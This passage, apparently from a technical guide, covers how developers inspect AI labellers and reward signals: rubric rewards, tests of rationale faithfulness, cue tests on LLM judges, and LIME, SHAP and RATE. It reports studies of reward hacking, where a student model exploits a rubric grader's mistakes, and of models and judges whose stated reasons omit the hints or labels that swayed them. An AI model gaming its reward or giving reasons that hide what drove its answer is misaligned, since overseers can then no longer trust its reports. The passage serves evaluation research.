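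Experts found other errors only by looking at the images. *Multi-task Learning for Chest X-ray Abnormality Classification on Noisy Labels* (2019) cites an analysis suggesting that a large proportion of the labels in ChestX-ray14, another public collection labelled from reports, are inaccurate. For *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019), a radiologist reviewed about 700 images from two large public medical datasets. The review checked the labels' accuracy and also found hidden stratification, where one label covers subgroups that differ in medically important ways, and classes that the labels failed to keep apart. When labels come from reports, published rules let a researcher who discovers such errors look up which word or negation rule produced a wrong label, then find every other report it affected. Oakden-Rayner recommends that teams publish their labelling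 rules and the results of a visual check with the data.

A label can also follow correctly from the report and still be wrong about the image. *VisualCheXbert* examines this discrepancy by comparing the labels of one radiologist, who saw only the reports, with those of five others, who labelled the images and settled each condition by majority vote. "The report denies pneumonia" may be a faithful explanation of a label, but it doesn't show that the lungs in the image are clear.

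Rules also lost ground on accuracy. *CheXbert* replaced them with a neural network trained on both rule-made and expert labels, and reported an improvement. Even a version trained only on reports labelled by hand did at least as well as the rules. The gain carries over to the student: *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021) found that better report labels led to better image models. In Snorkel's own X-ray project, 18 functions applied to 3,851 reports produced an image model with an AUC of 72.0, against 76.2 with hand labels. (AUC is the chance, here in percent, that the model ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one.)

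Language models continued the move away from rules. *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models and multi-type annotations* (2024) used one to label two public collections and reports higher-quality labels than competing labellers produced. It notes that rules may handle complex or badly written sentences poorly. This is the developers' own comparison, but it fits the earlier results, which also show labellers in this field becoming more accurate and harder to inspect.

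### Scores built from written criteria

Word lists and grammar rules are of little use for judging whether a long answer is good. For that, developers increasingly use a rubric, in which a language model grades each written criterion separately and a formula combines the grades. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula:

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right).$$

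Here s is 1 if the grader decides that a criterion holds and 0 otherwise, w is the criterion's weight, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. A negative weight marks something the answer should avoid. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an automatic check of a maths answer is a special case, with one criterion of weight 1 that compares the answer with the known solution, and in that case the whole annotator is readable.

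Suppose the studio also trains an assistant that answers players' questions, and one player asks how to get a refund. The rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct refund deadline | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Links to the refund form | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Thanks the player for writing | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | 5/10 = 0.5 | 5/10 = 0.5 |

The answers tie, although B gives the player a wrong date. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* warns that an answer failing a critical criterion can make up for the lost reward by meeting easier ones. But the cause and possible repairs are visible in the table. A fourth criterion, "gives a wrong deadline", with a weight of −4 would cut B's score to 0.1. The studio could also group criteria so that an answer earns the points only if it meets all of them.

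Reward models with several parts work in a similar way. They score qualities such as accuracy and politeness separately, then combine the scores using weights that a developer can inspect. In both designs a developer can check the arithmetic, but the numbers that go into it usually come from a neural network. The table shows that answer B lost five points for the deadline, but not why the grader decided that the deadline was wrong, or whether the grader followed the criterion as written.

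### What students learn from rubric scores

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions with rubric rewards. One language model graded the answers during training, and a panel of three stronger models graded test answers against the same criteria. The panel matched human experts about as well as human experts match each other, but its grades are not gold labels.

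When GPT-4o-mini was the grader, the student learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. Before training, GPT-4o-mini gave credit that most of the panel would have withheld on 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the science criteria. Among medical criteria for which the student had just begun to receive credit, the whole panel rejected that credit in 39% of cases at the start of training and 65% by the end. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

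The wrong credits fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, a criterion asked for several things and the grader gave credit when the answer met only some of them. For example, a criterion might require the answer to name a drug and explain why it is safe, and the grader might accept an answer that only named it. In another 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The stronger grader made far fewer of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions, so a developer may avoid some of them with any grader by limiting each criterion to a single, explicit demand.

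Accurate grading did not solve the problem either, because an answer can meet the written criteria and still be worse. After medical training with the stronger grader, a panel of judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised the answers' scores by 1.07 points for completeness but lowered them by 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

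The readable part of the rubrics suggests a reason. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria by what they ask for and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that checked whether claims were true or penalised unwanted content. Training on these scores tends to reward a student model for longer answers with more claims, and the number of incorrect claims rose along with the length. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers trained only once in each setting. Still, a developer can make this count before training starts, which would be impossible with a reward model that produces a single unexplained score.

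The experiment compares the trained student with the model it started from, so it does not show that a single overall score would have produced a better student. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, argues for combining signals and cites work in which a mixture of automatic checks for closed problems and rubric scores for open questions did better than either alone. Where no automatic check exists, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to watch for the problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from a different model family grades the student's answers to unfamiliar questions, and the developer tracks the fraction of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. If that fraction keeps rising, the student is learning the training judge's mistakes.

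## Asking the annotator for its reasons and testing the answer

Developers who want accurate labels often use a prompted language model, whose rules for labeling aren't written down anywhere. The cheapest way to find out why it gave a label is to ask. The studio can add a line to its prompt, such as "give the label, then one sentence explaining it", and pay for a few more words of output per message. This gives it a plain-English rationale for each of its 100,000 labels without access to the model's workings.

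Those rationales can be convincing and false because of the way a language model writes them. It produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If the label comes first, the written reason can't have caused it. If the reason comes first, the label depends on it, but whatever biases the label can also bias the reason. For example, the biased annotator from earlier, which marks most harmless dialect messages as toxic, might write "the tone is hostile" about one of them and then label it toxic. The label follows from the reason, but the dialect produced both, and the rationale doesn't mention dialect.

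Someone who read 8,000 such rationales would probably think a strict moderator had written them. To catch the problem, researchers add a detail to the input that shouldn't affect the output, see whether the output changes, and check whether the rationale mentions the detail.

### Hints that models follow but don't mention

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this kind of test to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues planted biasing features in prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their step-by-step reasoning never mentioned the planted feature.

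Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Young tested 12 of them, all with public weights, on 498 multiple-choice exam questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young told the models in one hint that a Stanford professor believed this answer was right, and in another that they had chosen it themselves in an earlier conversation. Whenever a model switched to the hinted answer, another language model checked whether the first model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

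Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where they switched answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted almost none of the difference. The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of those presented as a professor's opinion, and only 35.5% of the claims about their own earlier answers. These rates may overstate how often an annotator would acknowledge its real biases, because a bias such as one against a dialect doesn't appear in the prompt as a sentence the model could refer to.

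Acknowledgement rates also depend on how the test is set up. Young reports that Chen and colleagues, using the same six types of hint in 2025, found a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit.

The developer's choice of which text to keep makes a large difference. The hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers, by a rough keyword count. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A studio that stores only the label and a one-sentence reason may be throwing away the more informative text, so it should save the working wherever the supplier provides it.

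In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges, whose work is closer to annotation than answering exam questions is. Six models each chose the better of two texts and gave a short reason, for 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative writing. The researchers attached invented details to the texts, such as marking one as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, and then swapped them. On the creative writing, swapping the dates changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text by 71 percentage points, and none of its reasons mentioned a date. The same swap shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 points on the factual pairs and 16 on the creative ones, and its reasons never mentioned a date either.

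Two of the judges did mention dates on the factual pairs, Gemma-3-27B in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3-235B in 57%, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On creative writing, they mentioned dates in 0% and 5% of their reasons, and the shifts were nearly as large. The judges are older models and the samples are small. A recent date is also arguably a fair reason to prefer a factual explanation, though it's hard to see why it should improve a story. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found the same failure to mention planted cues, but its design is so similar that it adds little independent support.

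Counting mentions of a hint is an imperfect way to measure faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that word searches can mislead because a text may mention a hint that had no influence. A rationale that omits one cause may still be right about the others, though that would be of little use to the studio if the omitted cause were the dialect.

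### The cue test

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) uses a more controlled test that measures changes in the verdict and in the rationale separately. In most of its experiments, a language model writes two summaries of the same document that differ in wording but not in content, so neither should win. Two people each checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. A judge reads the document and both summaries, picks one or declares a tie, and explains its choice in two to four sentences.

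The researchers then repeat the comparison and change only the labels next to the summaries. The blind condition has no labels. In the true condition, the labels attribute summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to older software that copies sentences out of the document. A language model wrote both summaries in these pairs, so "true" means only the standard order of the labels. The swapped condition reverses that order. The placebo condition uses official-looking badges that carry no information. In the last condition, the judge decides with swapped labels, then sees the true ones and may revise its verdict.

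Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each served as judges on a new collection of 1,000 summaries. The table gives the lowest and highest counts among the five, out of 1,000 comparisons per judge. The "direct" judges gave only a verdict and a reason, and the other two ways of prompting are described below.

| Labels | Direct: chose summary 1 | Criteria first: chose summary 1 | Criteria first: ties | Locked notes: chose summary 1 | Locked notes: ties |
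|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460–550 | 97–206 | 710–840 | 34–93 | 824–937 |
| True | 750–1,000 | 660–920 | 76–215 | 39–90 | 825–925 |
| Swapped | 750–1,000 | 645–898 | 71–210 | 39–91 | 823–923 |
| Placebo | 230–1,000 | 127–880 | 95–240 | 39–97 | 816–928 |

The direct judges never declared a tie. Without labels, they split their choices about evenly, but with the true labels, three of the five chose summary 1 every time.

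Tapwal and colleagues measure a label's pull as the fraction of all movement in the verdicts that goes towards the summary the label favours. With swapped labels, the direct judges score about zero, even though the labels changed their verdicts. The judges still chose summary 1 in 750 to 1,000 cases, far more often than without labels, although it now carried the other label. So the test is good evidence that irrelevant labels disturb verdicts, but weaker evidence that the verdicts followed the labels' content.

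After the late reveal of the true labels, the direct judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts. This result is also hard to interpret. The same judges had mostly chosen summary 1 under both sets of labels, so following the labels can't easily explain the reversals. They may have treated the correction itself as a request for a different answer.

To measure changes in the rationale alone, the researchers take only cases where the judge gave the same verdict with labels as without. They convert each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and compute the distance

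$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos(\text{explanation with labels},\ \text{explanation without})}{2}.$$

A distance of 0 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, and 1 means they point in opposite directions. The study reports averages of 0.75 to 0.81, which it presents as evidence of substantial rewriting. By this formula, 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, which would be very unusual for two short texts about the same pair of summaries. The reported figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, another measure the study defines, so they are weak evidence of how much the explanations changed.

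A second measure compares an explanation's wording with descriptions of the favoured label and the other label to see which is closer. About 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations and 25–35% of Llama-3.1-8B's aligned with the favoured label, but no more than about 10% did for the other three judges. Placebo badges had roughly the same effect on Mistral and Llama. The aligned explanations have the opposite fault to those that leave out a cause, because they adopt the language of a label that did not change the verdict.

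### Locking the evidence before the verdict

To make the judges reason more carefully, Tapwal and colleagues told them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. This helped a great deal when the summaries had no labels, and the judges called most of the equal pairs ties. When the true labels were shown, the number of ties fell from 710–840 to 76–215. For every judge, more verdicts moved to the favoured summary than with the direct prompt. The criteria on their own gave the judges more ways to justify a choice.

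The second remedy fixes the evidence first:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary under the four criteria. Each note must quote or point to the passage that supports it, and the judge may not state a preference.
2. The notes are now locked. Using only them, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion.
3. The scores are combined into a verdict, with equal weights unless the developer chooses others, and the judge adds one sentence of justification that refers to the notes.

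With locked notes, the judges declared between 816 and 937 ties in every condition and split the few remaining verdicts almost evenly. Only 5–22% of verdicts changed after the late reveal. Locking also reduced the effect of padding one summary with redundant text. The padding moved at most 2% of verdicts to the longer summary, compared with 4–11% for direct judges and 9–14% for judges that had only the criteria.

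Much of this improvement comes from the judge calling ties. A tie is the right answer for these pairs, but a judge that answered "tie" to everything would appear just as unaffected by labels. The study doesn't separately report how often a judge with locked notes picks the better summary when one is better, and a developer would need to know that before using the judge to produce preferences. The judge also sees the labels while it writes its notes, so a label can still affect which passages it quotes.

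Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one task, comparing two summaries, and that they give no confidence intervals, repeated runs or measured costs. They also acknowledge that their results depend on the tool used to score the explanations. They treat stability under changed labels as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

The studio can easily apply the first lesson by leaving irrelevant details, such as the player's name or rank, out of the prompt. It can't remove the dialect this way, because the dialect is in the message. It could also have the annotator quote the offending words before giving a label, and have a program check that those words occur in the message. This would catch quotes the annotator invented, but not a bad reason for objecting to words that are in the message.

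### Asking for the rule instead of the reason

A developer can also ask the annotator for its general rule before it labels anything. In a game, the message "you are awful at this" may be toxic because it insults another player, but fall outside a definition of hate speech because it doesn't target a protected group. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) use this example in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* to show that a model may apply a definition it picked up in training instead of the one in the prompt.

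Their underlying study, *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), measures the gap. The researchers asked nine models questions such as "In your own words, what makes content toxic?" and compared the answers with the official definitions of five datasets from social media, game chat, news comments and a forum. They scored the similarity between each answer and definition with six embedding models and averaged the scores. To examine how similarity related to accuracy, they added a sixth dataset, which gave 54 combinations of model and dataset.

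Within a dataset, models whose definition was closer to the official one tended to label more accurately. After the researchers removed the differences between datasets, the correlation was 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62), so the similarity score accounts for about a sixth of the remaining variation in accuracy. The correlation rose to 0.62 when the prompt included a few labelled examples. Three measures of whether a model had memorised the dataset's texts showed no positive link to accuracy. The result is correlational, and better models may simply write better definitions, but the check takes only a handful of prompts and needs no gold labels.

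The similarity score helps the developer choose between models, and reading the definition shows what to fix. If the annotator writes that toxicity includes "any insult", and the studio's policy allows friendly insults between teammates, the studio has quickly found a likely source of wrong labels. It won't find the dialect rule this way, because an annotator that treats dialect as hostile would probably define toxicity the same way as one that doesn't.

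Adding the right definition to the prompt helps less than one would expect, raising average accuracy by about two points. The models first labelled each text knowing only the name of the task. The researchers then added the definition, a few examples, or both, and also tried software that picks examples automatically. These better prompts corrected only 34.8% of the first errors, ranging from 27.8% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 44.2% for Mistral-Small-24B, so the larger model was harder to correct.

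Models that respond well to instructions also respond to bad ones. When given one of the wrong definitions, Mistral-Small-24B corrected 73.7% of its initial errors but changed 21.0% of its correct labels to incorrect ones.

### Confidence under the wrong definition

Developers often ask for a confidence score with each label and send the doubtful cases to people. Casanova and colleagues collected a score from 0 to 100 with every label, then tested whether the scores fell when they supplied a definition written for a different dataset.

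The wrong definitions changed how the models labeled texts. Narrow ones, which require an attack on someone's identity, left the share of texts marked positive 7 to 12 percentage points below the true share. Broad ones, which cover anything rude or discouraging, pushed it 9 to 13 points above. On the news comments, accuracy was 78.4% with one borrowed definition and 61.6% with another. Average confidence, however, stayed between 85.0% and 90.6% with the borrowed definitions, compared with 88.1% for the right one, and was highest with a narrow definition of hate speech from the news dataset.

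That definition was also slightly more accurate on average than the right ones, at 82.6% against 82.0%, so a "wrong" definition doesn't always produce worse labels. But the wrong definition that did worst, at 76.4% accuracy, had an average confidence of 88.5%. Casanova and colleagues suggest that this figure reflects how certain the model is given its instructions. Nothing in the prompt would show the model that the studio had pasted in the wrong policy.

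Confidence does help predict which errors a developer can fix with a better prompt. The repair rate was 51.8% for errors the models made with 60–70% confidence and 20.8% for errors they made with more than 90%. If the studio has people check only the messages labeled with low confidence, many of the errors that are hardest to fix with prompts will stay in its training data.

All nine models date from 2023 to early 2025, and the main tests cover only yes-or-no toxicity labels. Newer annotators may follow definitions more closely. The studio can repeat the test on its own annotator by running a few hundred messages with the studio's definition and then with an unsuitable one. If the labels change but the confidence doesn't, the studio can't rely on the confidence figure to detect a badly written policy.

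### How to grade a rationale

The studio can't read 100,000 rationales, so it may want another language model to grade them. The best evidence on how to word the grading question comes from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026), which examined explanations of denied requests, such as applications for public housing, rather than annotators' rationales. In one case, a family had assets over the legal limit and owned a suitable home, either of which made it ineligible. The explanation was true but mentioned only the assets, so a family that brought its assets under the limit and reapplied would be turned down again.

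These decisions came from written rules that a program could run, so Arunkumar V could compute exactly whether changing the facts named in an explanation could reverse the decision. Three LLM judges then rated 2,800 explanations by 20 models on a scale from 1 to 5. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave a 4 or 5 to between 84% and 89% of the explanations. But when a judge's ratings of an explanation that could help the applicant and one that couldn't were compared, the helpful one was rated higher only 56–62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The ratings were no better at identifying explanations that named a rule that had applied.

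The same judges also rated whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request allowed. By the same measure, GPT-6 Luna was right in 97% of comparisons this time and Gemma-4-31B in 92%, but Qwen3.8-27B in only 67%. The exact check was needed to find out which judges were reliable.

Chat labels can have several sufficient causes too. Suppose the annotator marks "uninstall, you trash" as toxic and gives the insult "trash" as its reason. A grader would accept that as correct. But if the annotator would also have marked "uninstall" on its own as toxic, the rationale is true but incomplete, and someone relying on it would predict the wrong label for the shorter message. A better test is whether the annotator would still mark the message as toxic without the part the rationale cites.

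The high scores probably won't carry over fully to chat labels, because the judges in the study could read the policy that made the decision, while a grader of chat labels would have to guess the annotator's hidden rule. The studio can avoid guessing by removing the words the annotator cited and running it again, which is the simplest form of the editing tests in the next section.

One of Arunkumar V's remedies does transfer easily. Asking the models to name every rule behind the denial, instead of leaving the number open, increased the share of explanations that could help the applicant. The gain was 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models with the most room to improve. The explanations got longer, and for most of the smaller models they also included more facts that had played no part in the denial. The studio could ask its annotator for every reason that would be enough by itself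 to make a message toxic.

Graders also differ in strictness, so a rate of faithful rationales from a single grader partly reflects how strict that grader is. In Young's exam study, a grader based on Claude Sonnet 4 found that Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the hint in 68.3% of cases. A second method, combining keyword matching with a panel of three other models, gave a rate of 98.9% on the same texts.

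### What a rationale is still good for

Rationales do carry some information about how a model behaves. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two details. A model gave a yes-or-no answer about the first case and explained it. A second model, the predictor, then guessed what the first would answer about the other case, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers report the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

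$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If the predictor is right 75% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%. The gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across the 18 models, which corresponds to 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by another model that gave the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

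Some explanations made the predictions worse. In about 6–9% of cases for the larger models, and 13–15% for the smallest, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong guess. One such explanation came from GPT-5.2, which had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car go straight and explained that it avoided active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

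The studio could run the same test on pairs of similar chat messages. Like other measures of fidelity, it needs no gold labels, and a good result would not prove that the rationales are faithful.

Even unreliable rationales can suggest what to test. If thousands of them cite "hostile tone" as a problem in messages that contain no insult, people should label those messages first. This doesn't establish whether a rationale also helps a moderator who sees it next to a single label.

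## Editing inputs to find what changes a label or score

A *counterfactual edit* changes one property of an input to see whether the label or score changes. For example, a developer can remove the words that an annotator cites and run it again. This requires only the ability to send inputs and read outputs, so she can do it even with a commercial model she can't inspect. Changing a word is easy, but tone, length and dialect are harder to change because almost any edit that alters them also alters something else.

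### Deleting words in combinations

In the earlier message "uninstall, you trash", either "uninstall" or "trash" alone is enough to produce the label "toxic". A developer who deletes one word at a time would conclude that neither matters, because the label never changes. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, avoid this mistake by deleting words in many combinations.

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, first deletes random words to make many shorter versions of the message. The annotator labels each version, and LIME records 1 for "toxic" and 0 for "not toxic", or a probability if the annotator provides one. It then fits a linear model, which gives each word a weight and predicts the output by adding a constant to the weights of the words that remain. The fit minimises

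$$\sum_i \pi_i\,\big(f(z_i) - g(z_i)\big)^2.$$

Here f(z) is the annotator's output for version z, g(z) is the linear model's prediction, and π is larger for versions closer to the original message. If all versions count equally, LIME gives "uninstall" and "trash" a weight of 0.5 each, gives "you" a weight of 0, and sets the constant to 0.25, so both words now get credit. But adding up weights can't express the rule that either word is enough, so the linear model predicts 1.25 for the full message and 0.75 for a version with only one of the two words, when the annotator outputs 1 in both cases.

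SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. Imagine adding the words to an empty message one at a time, in every possible order. A word's SHAP value is the average change in the output at the moment the word goes in:

$$S_t = \sum_{T' \subseteq T \setminus \{t\}} \frac{|T'|!\,(|T|-|T'|-1)!}{|T|!}\,\big[f(T' \cup \{t\}) - f(T')\big].$$

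T is the set of words in the message, and the sum runs over every subset T′ that leaves out the word t. In half of all the orders in which the words can be added, "uninstall" goes in before "trash" and changes the output from 0 to 1. In the other half, "trash" has already made the message toxic, so adding "uninstall" changes nothing. The average change is 0.5, which is the value of "uninstall". "Trash" also gets 0.5. A ten-word message has 1,024 possible versions, so SHAP software usually tests only a sample of them.

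A moderator can't tell from these values whether one of the words is enough by itself to get a message marked as toxic. If the annotator marked a message as toxic only when it contained both words, each word would again have a SHAP value of 0.5. To find out whether "uninstall" is enough, someone has to send it to the annotator by itself.

### Why broken sentences mislead

Deleting words often leaves text that nobody would write. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". A classifier trained on ordinary sentences may respond unpredictably to such fragments, and LIME then fits its weights to those responses. Deletion can also change the meaning. Removing "gun is" from the harmless message "that gun is trash" leaves "that trash", which could be about a player.

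Mihaila and colleagues instead keep the chosen words unchanged and have Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new words in the gaps. Half of the 20 versions of each text are meant to preserve the label, and half are meant to change it. On 150 texts, they compared the resulting word scores with the words that people had marked as important. The new method scored a marked word higher than an unmarked one 68% of the time on film reviews and 60% of the time on ungrammatical sentences, compared with 50% for a random ranking. Their reported gains over LIME imply that LIME's figures were about 51% and 25%.

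This comparison favours explanations that people find sensible. If an annotator reacts to harmless dialect words, a faithful explanation would include words that no person had marked and score badly. The researchers also used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, but a developer looking for systematic errors mostly needs explanations of wrong labels.

### Word scores for sexism labels

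*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) used SHAP to study sexism labels on English and Spanish tweets, each labelled by six people. The researchers trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on the labels and computed SHAP values for the tweets it correctly marked as sexist. In English, the words with the highest average values included "slut", "women", "girls" and "wife". The top 50 words accounted for 40% of the total importance in English and 45% in Spanish.

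The researchers concluded that the content of the tweets, rather than demographic characteristics, drives the model's decisions. But BERT received only the text, so the test could hardly have shown an effect of the annotators' demographics. The word list includes "women" and "wife", which aren't insults, so the classifier may be reacting to the topic. The SHAP averages can't show whether it is, because they leave out the harmless tweets that BERT wrongly marked as sexist.

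These values also explain BERT, not the large language models that the study tested as annotators. When prompting those models, Mohammadi and colleagues put the high-scoring words in bold. Accuracy on the English tweets rose from 50% to 59% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, but fell from 76% to 73% for GPT-4o. The English test had only 326 tweets, so the drop could easily be chance. Telling the models to answer as a person of a given gender, age and background brought little or no improvement.

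The study also reports that demographics account for 8% of the variation in the human labels. That figure seems too high, because the 8% looks like random variation. The model's variances are 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for individual annotators and 0.30 for language. This kind of model conventionally assigns a variance of 3.29 to random variation. With that included in the total, the other three sources make up 92.3%, which is the study's figure for everything except the 8%.

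### The average effect of a property

Word scores are little use for a property such as helpfulness, which depends on the whole answer. This matters most for reward models, which score whole answers. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define what a developer would want to measure as an average treatment effect:

$$\text{average effect} = E\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big].$$

X is the prompt, Y(1) is an answer with the property, Y(0) is an otherwise identical answer without it, and R is the reward model's score. A real dataset contains only one of the two answers.

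Comparing the average score of answers that have a property with the average score of answers that don't can misstate the property's effect, because the two groups may also differ in other ways that affect the score. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 for a positive film review and subtracts 0.7 for typos. If 60% of the negative reviews and 10% of the positive ones contain typos, the averages differ by 0.3 + 0.7 × (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.65, more than twice the true effect of sentiment. If the reward model ignored sentiment, the averages would still differ by 0.35. Collecting more reviews of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

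### Rewriting twice

A developer could instead ask a language model to rewrite each negative review as a positive one and change nothing else, but language models tend to make other corrections too. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever the instruction was.

RATE estimates an attribute's effect on a score by comparing two rewrites, because rewriting a text can also change other things, such as typos. Suppose a negative review full of typos scores 1.0 and a model's positive rewrite scores 2.0. The model then rewrites the positive version to make it negative again, and this version scores 1.7. Neither rewrite has the typos, so the difference between them, 2.0 − 1.7 = 0.3, is the estimated effect of sentiment. The difference between the two negative versions, 1.7 − 1.0 = 0.7, came from fixing the typos.

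The general argument splits the score into two parts. Let w be 1 if the text has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Let z stand for everything the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic, and e for the incidental features it may change, such as typos and layout. If the score is A(w, z) + B(e), then for a text that starts without the property

$$\text{one rewrite:} \quad A(1,z) - A(0,z) + B(e') - B(e),$$
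$$\text{two rewrites:} \quad A(1,z) - A(0,z) + B(e') - B(e'').$$

Here e′ and e″ are the incidental features after the first and second rewrite. With one rewrite, B(e′) − B(e) includes all the tidying and doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. With two, both texts have been through the rewriter, so B(e′) − B(e″) averages to zero over many texts.

For texts that start with the property, RATE removes it, puts it back and subtracts the scores in the same way. It then averages the two groups' results, weighted by group size. Reber and colleagues also recommend examining each group separately, because making helpful answers unhelpful may change the score by a different amount than making unhelpful answers helpful.

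### When the correction fails

The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. If GPT-4o added a friendly closing line whenever it made a review positive, and removed it when making the review negative again, RATE would count the effect of that line as part of the effect of sentiment. If the line raised the score by 0.2, the real effect of sentiment in the example would be only 0.1.

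The second assumption is additivity, meaning that typos lower the score by the same amount in positive and negative reviews. Suppose they lower it by 0.7 in a negative review but by 1.2 in a positive one. A positive version of the original review with its typos intact would then score 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8, compared with 1.0 for the negative original. Positive sentiment therefore lowers that review's score by 0.2, but RATE would still estimate a 0.3 increase because it compares only the tidy versions.

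Reber and colleagues prove that when both assumptions hold, the estimate is right on average and becomes more precise as the number of texts grows. They describe the assumptions as sufficient conditions that show the method can work, and don't claim that real rewriters always meet them.

The studio could use RATE on its chat annotator by having a model rewrite harmless messages into the dialect and back. The first assumption would be the main worry, because a rewriter that adds insults only when it writes in the dialect would make the annotator appear biased even if it isn't. Speakers of the dialect should read a sample of the rewrites before anyone trusts the result.

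### RATE on real reward models

Reber and colleagues first tested RATE on a case where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and measured whether the vowel affected a reward model's score. One review with typos scored −7.6. A GPT-4o rewrite that began with a consonant scored −5.6, and so did a second rewrite that restored the vowel. Comparing the review with typos to the first rewrite suggested that the vowel lowered the score by 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites suggested that it had no effect. Across the dataset, the estimates from the simple comparison and the single rewrite both moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

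A second test used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of length, which should be about zero. Reviews were selected so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The simple comparison then showed a large effect of length. The single rewrite's estimate was much closer to zero but still drifted below it, while RATE's estimate did not drift.

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several reward models that had scored well on a public benchmark. The simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that the well-known bias of reward models towards long answers "may actually be mainly an artifact" of how people had measured it. One of the models, from the company NCSOFT, was designed to reduce that bias. By RATE's estimate, it had improved less than it seemed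 and may have started to penalise complex answers.

In the later paper *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five strong reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist, which is evidence against dismissing length bias altogether. The studies tested different models, and a longer answer can be padded or more detailed. The wording of the instruction to the rewriter partly determines which kind of length RATE measures.

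The method is cheap enough for routine use. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. But there is no gold standard for a good rewrite, so a person still has to read some of the rewrites and judge whether the intended property changed.

### Explaining a single preference

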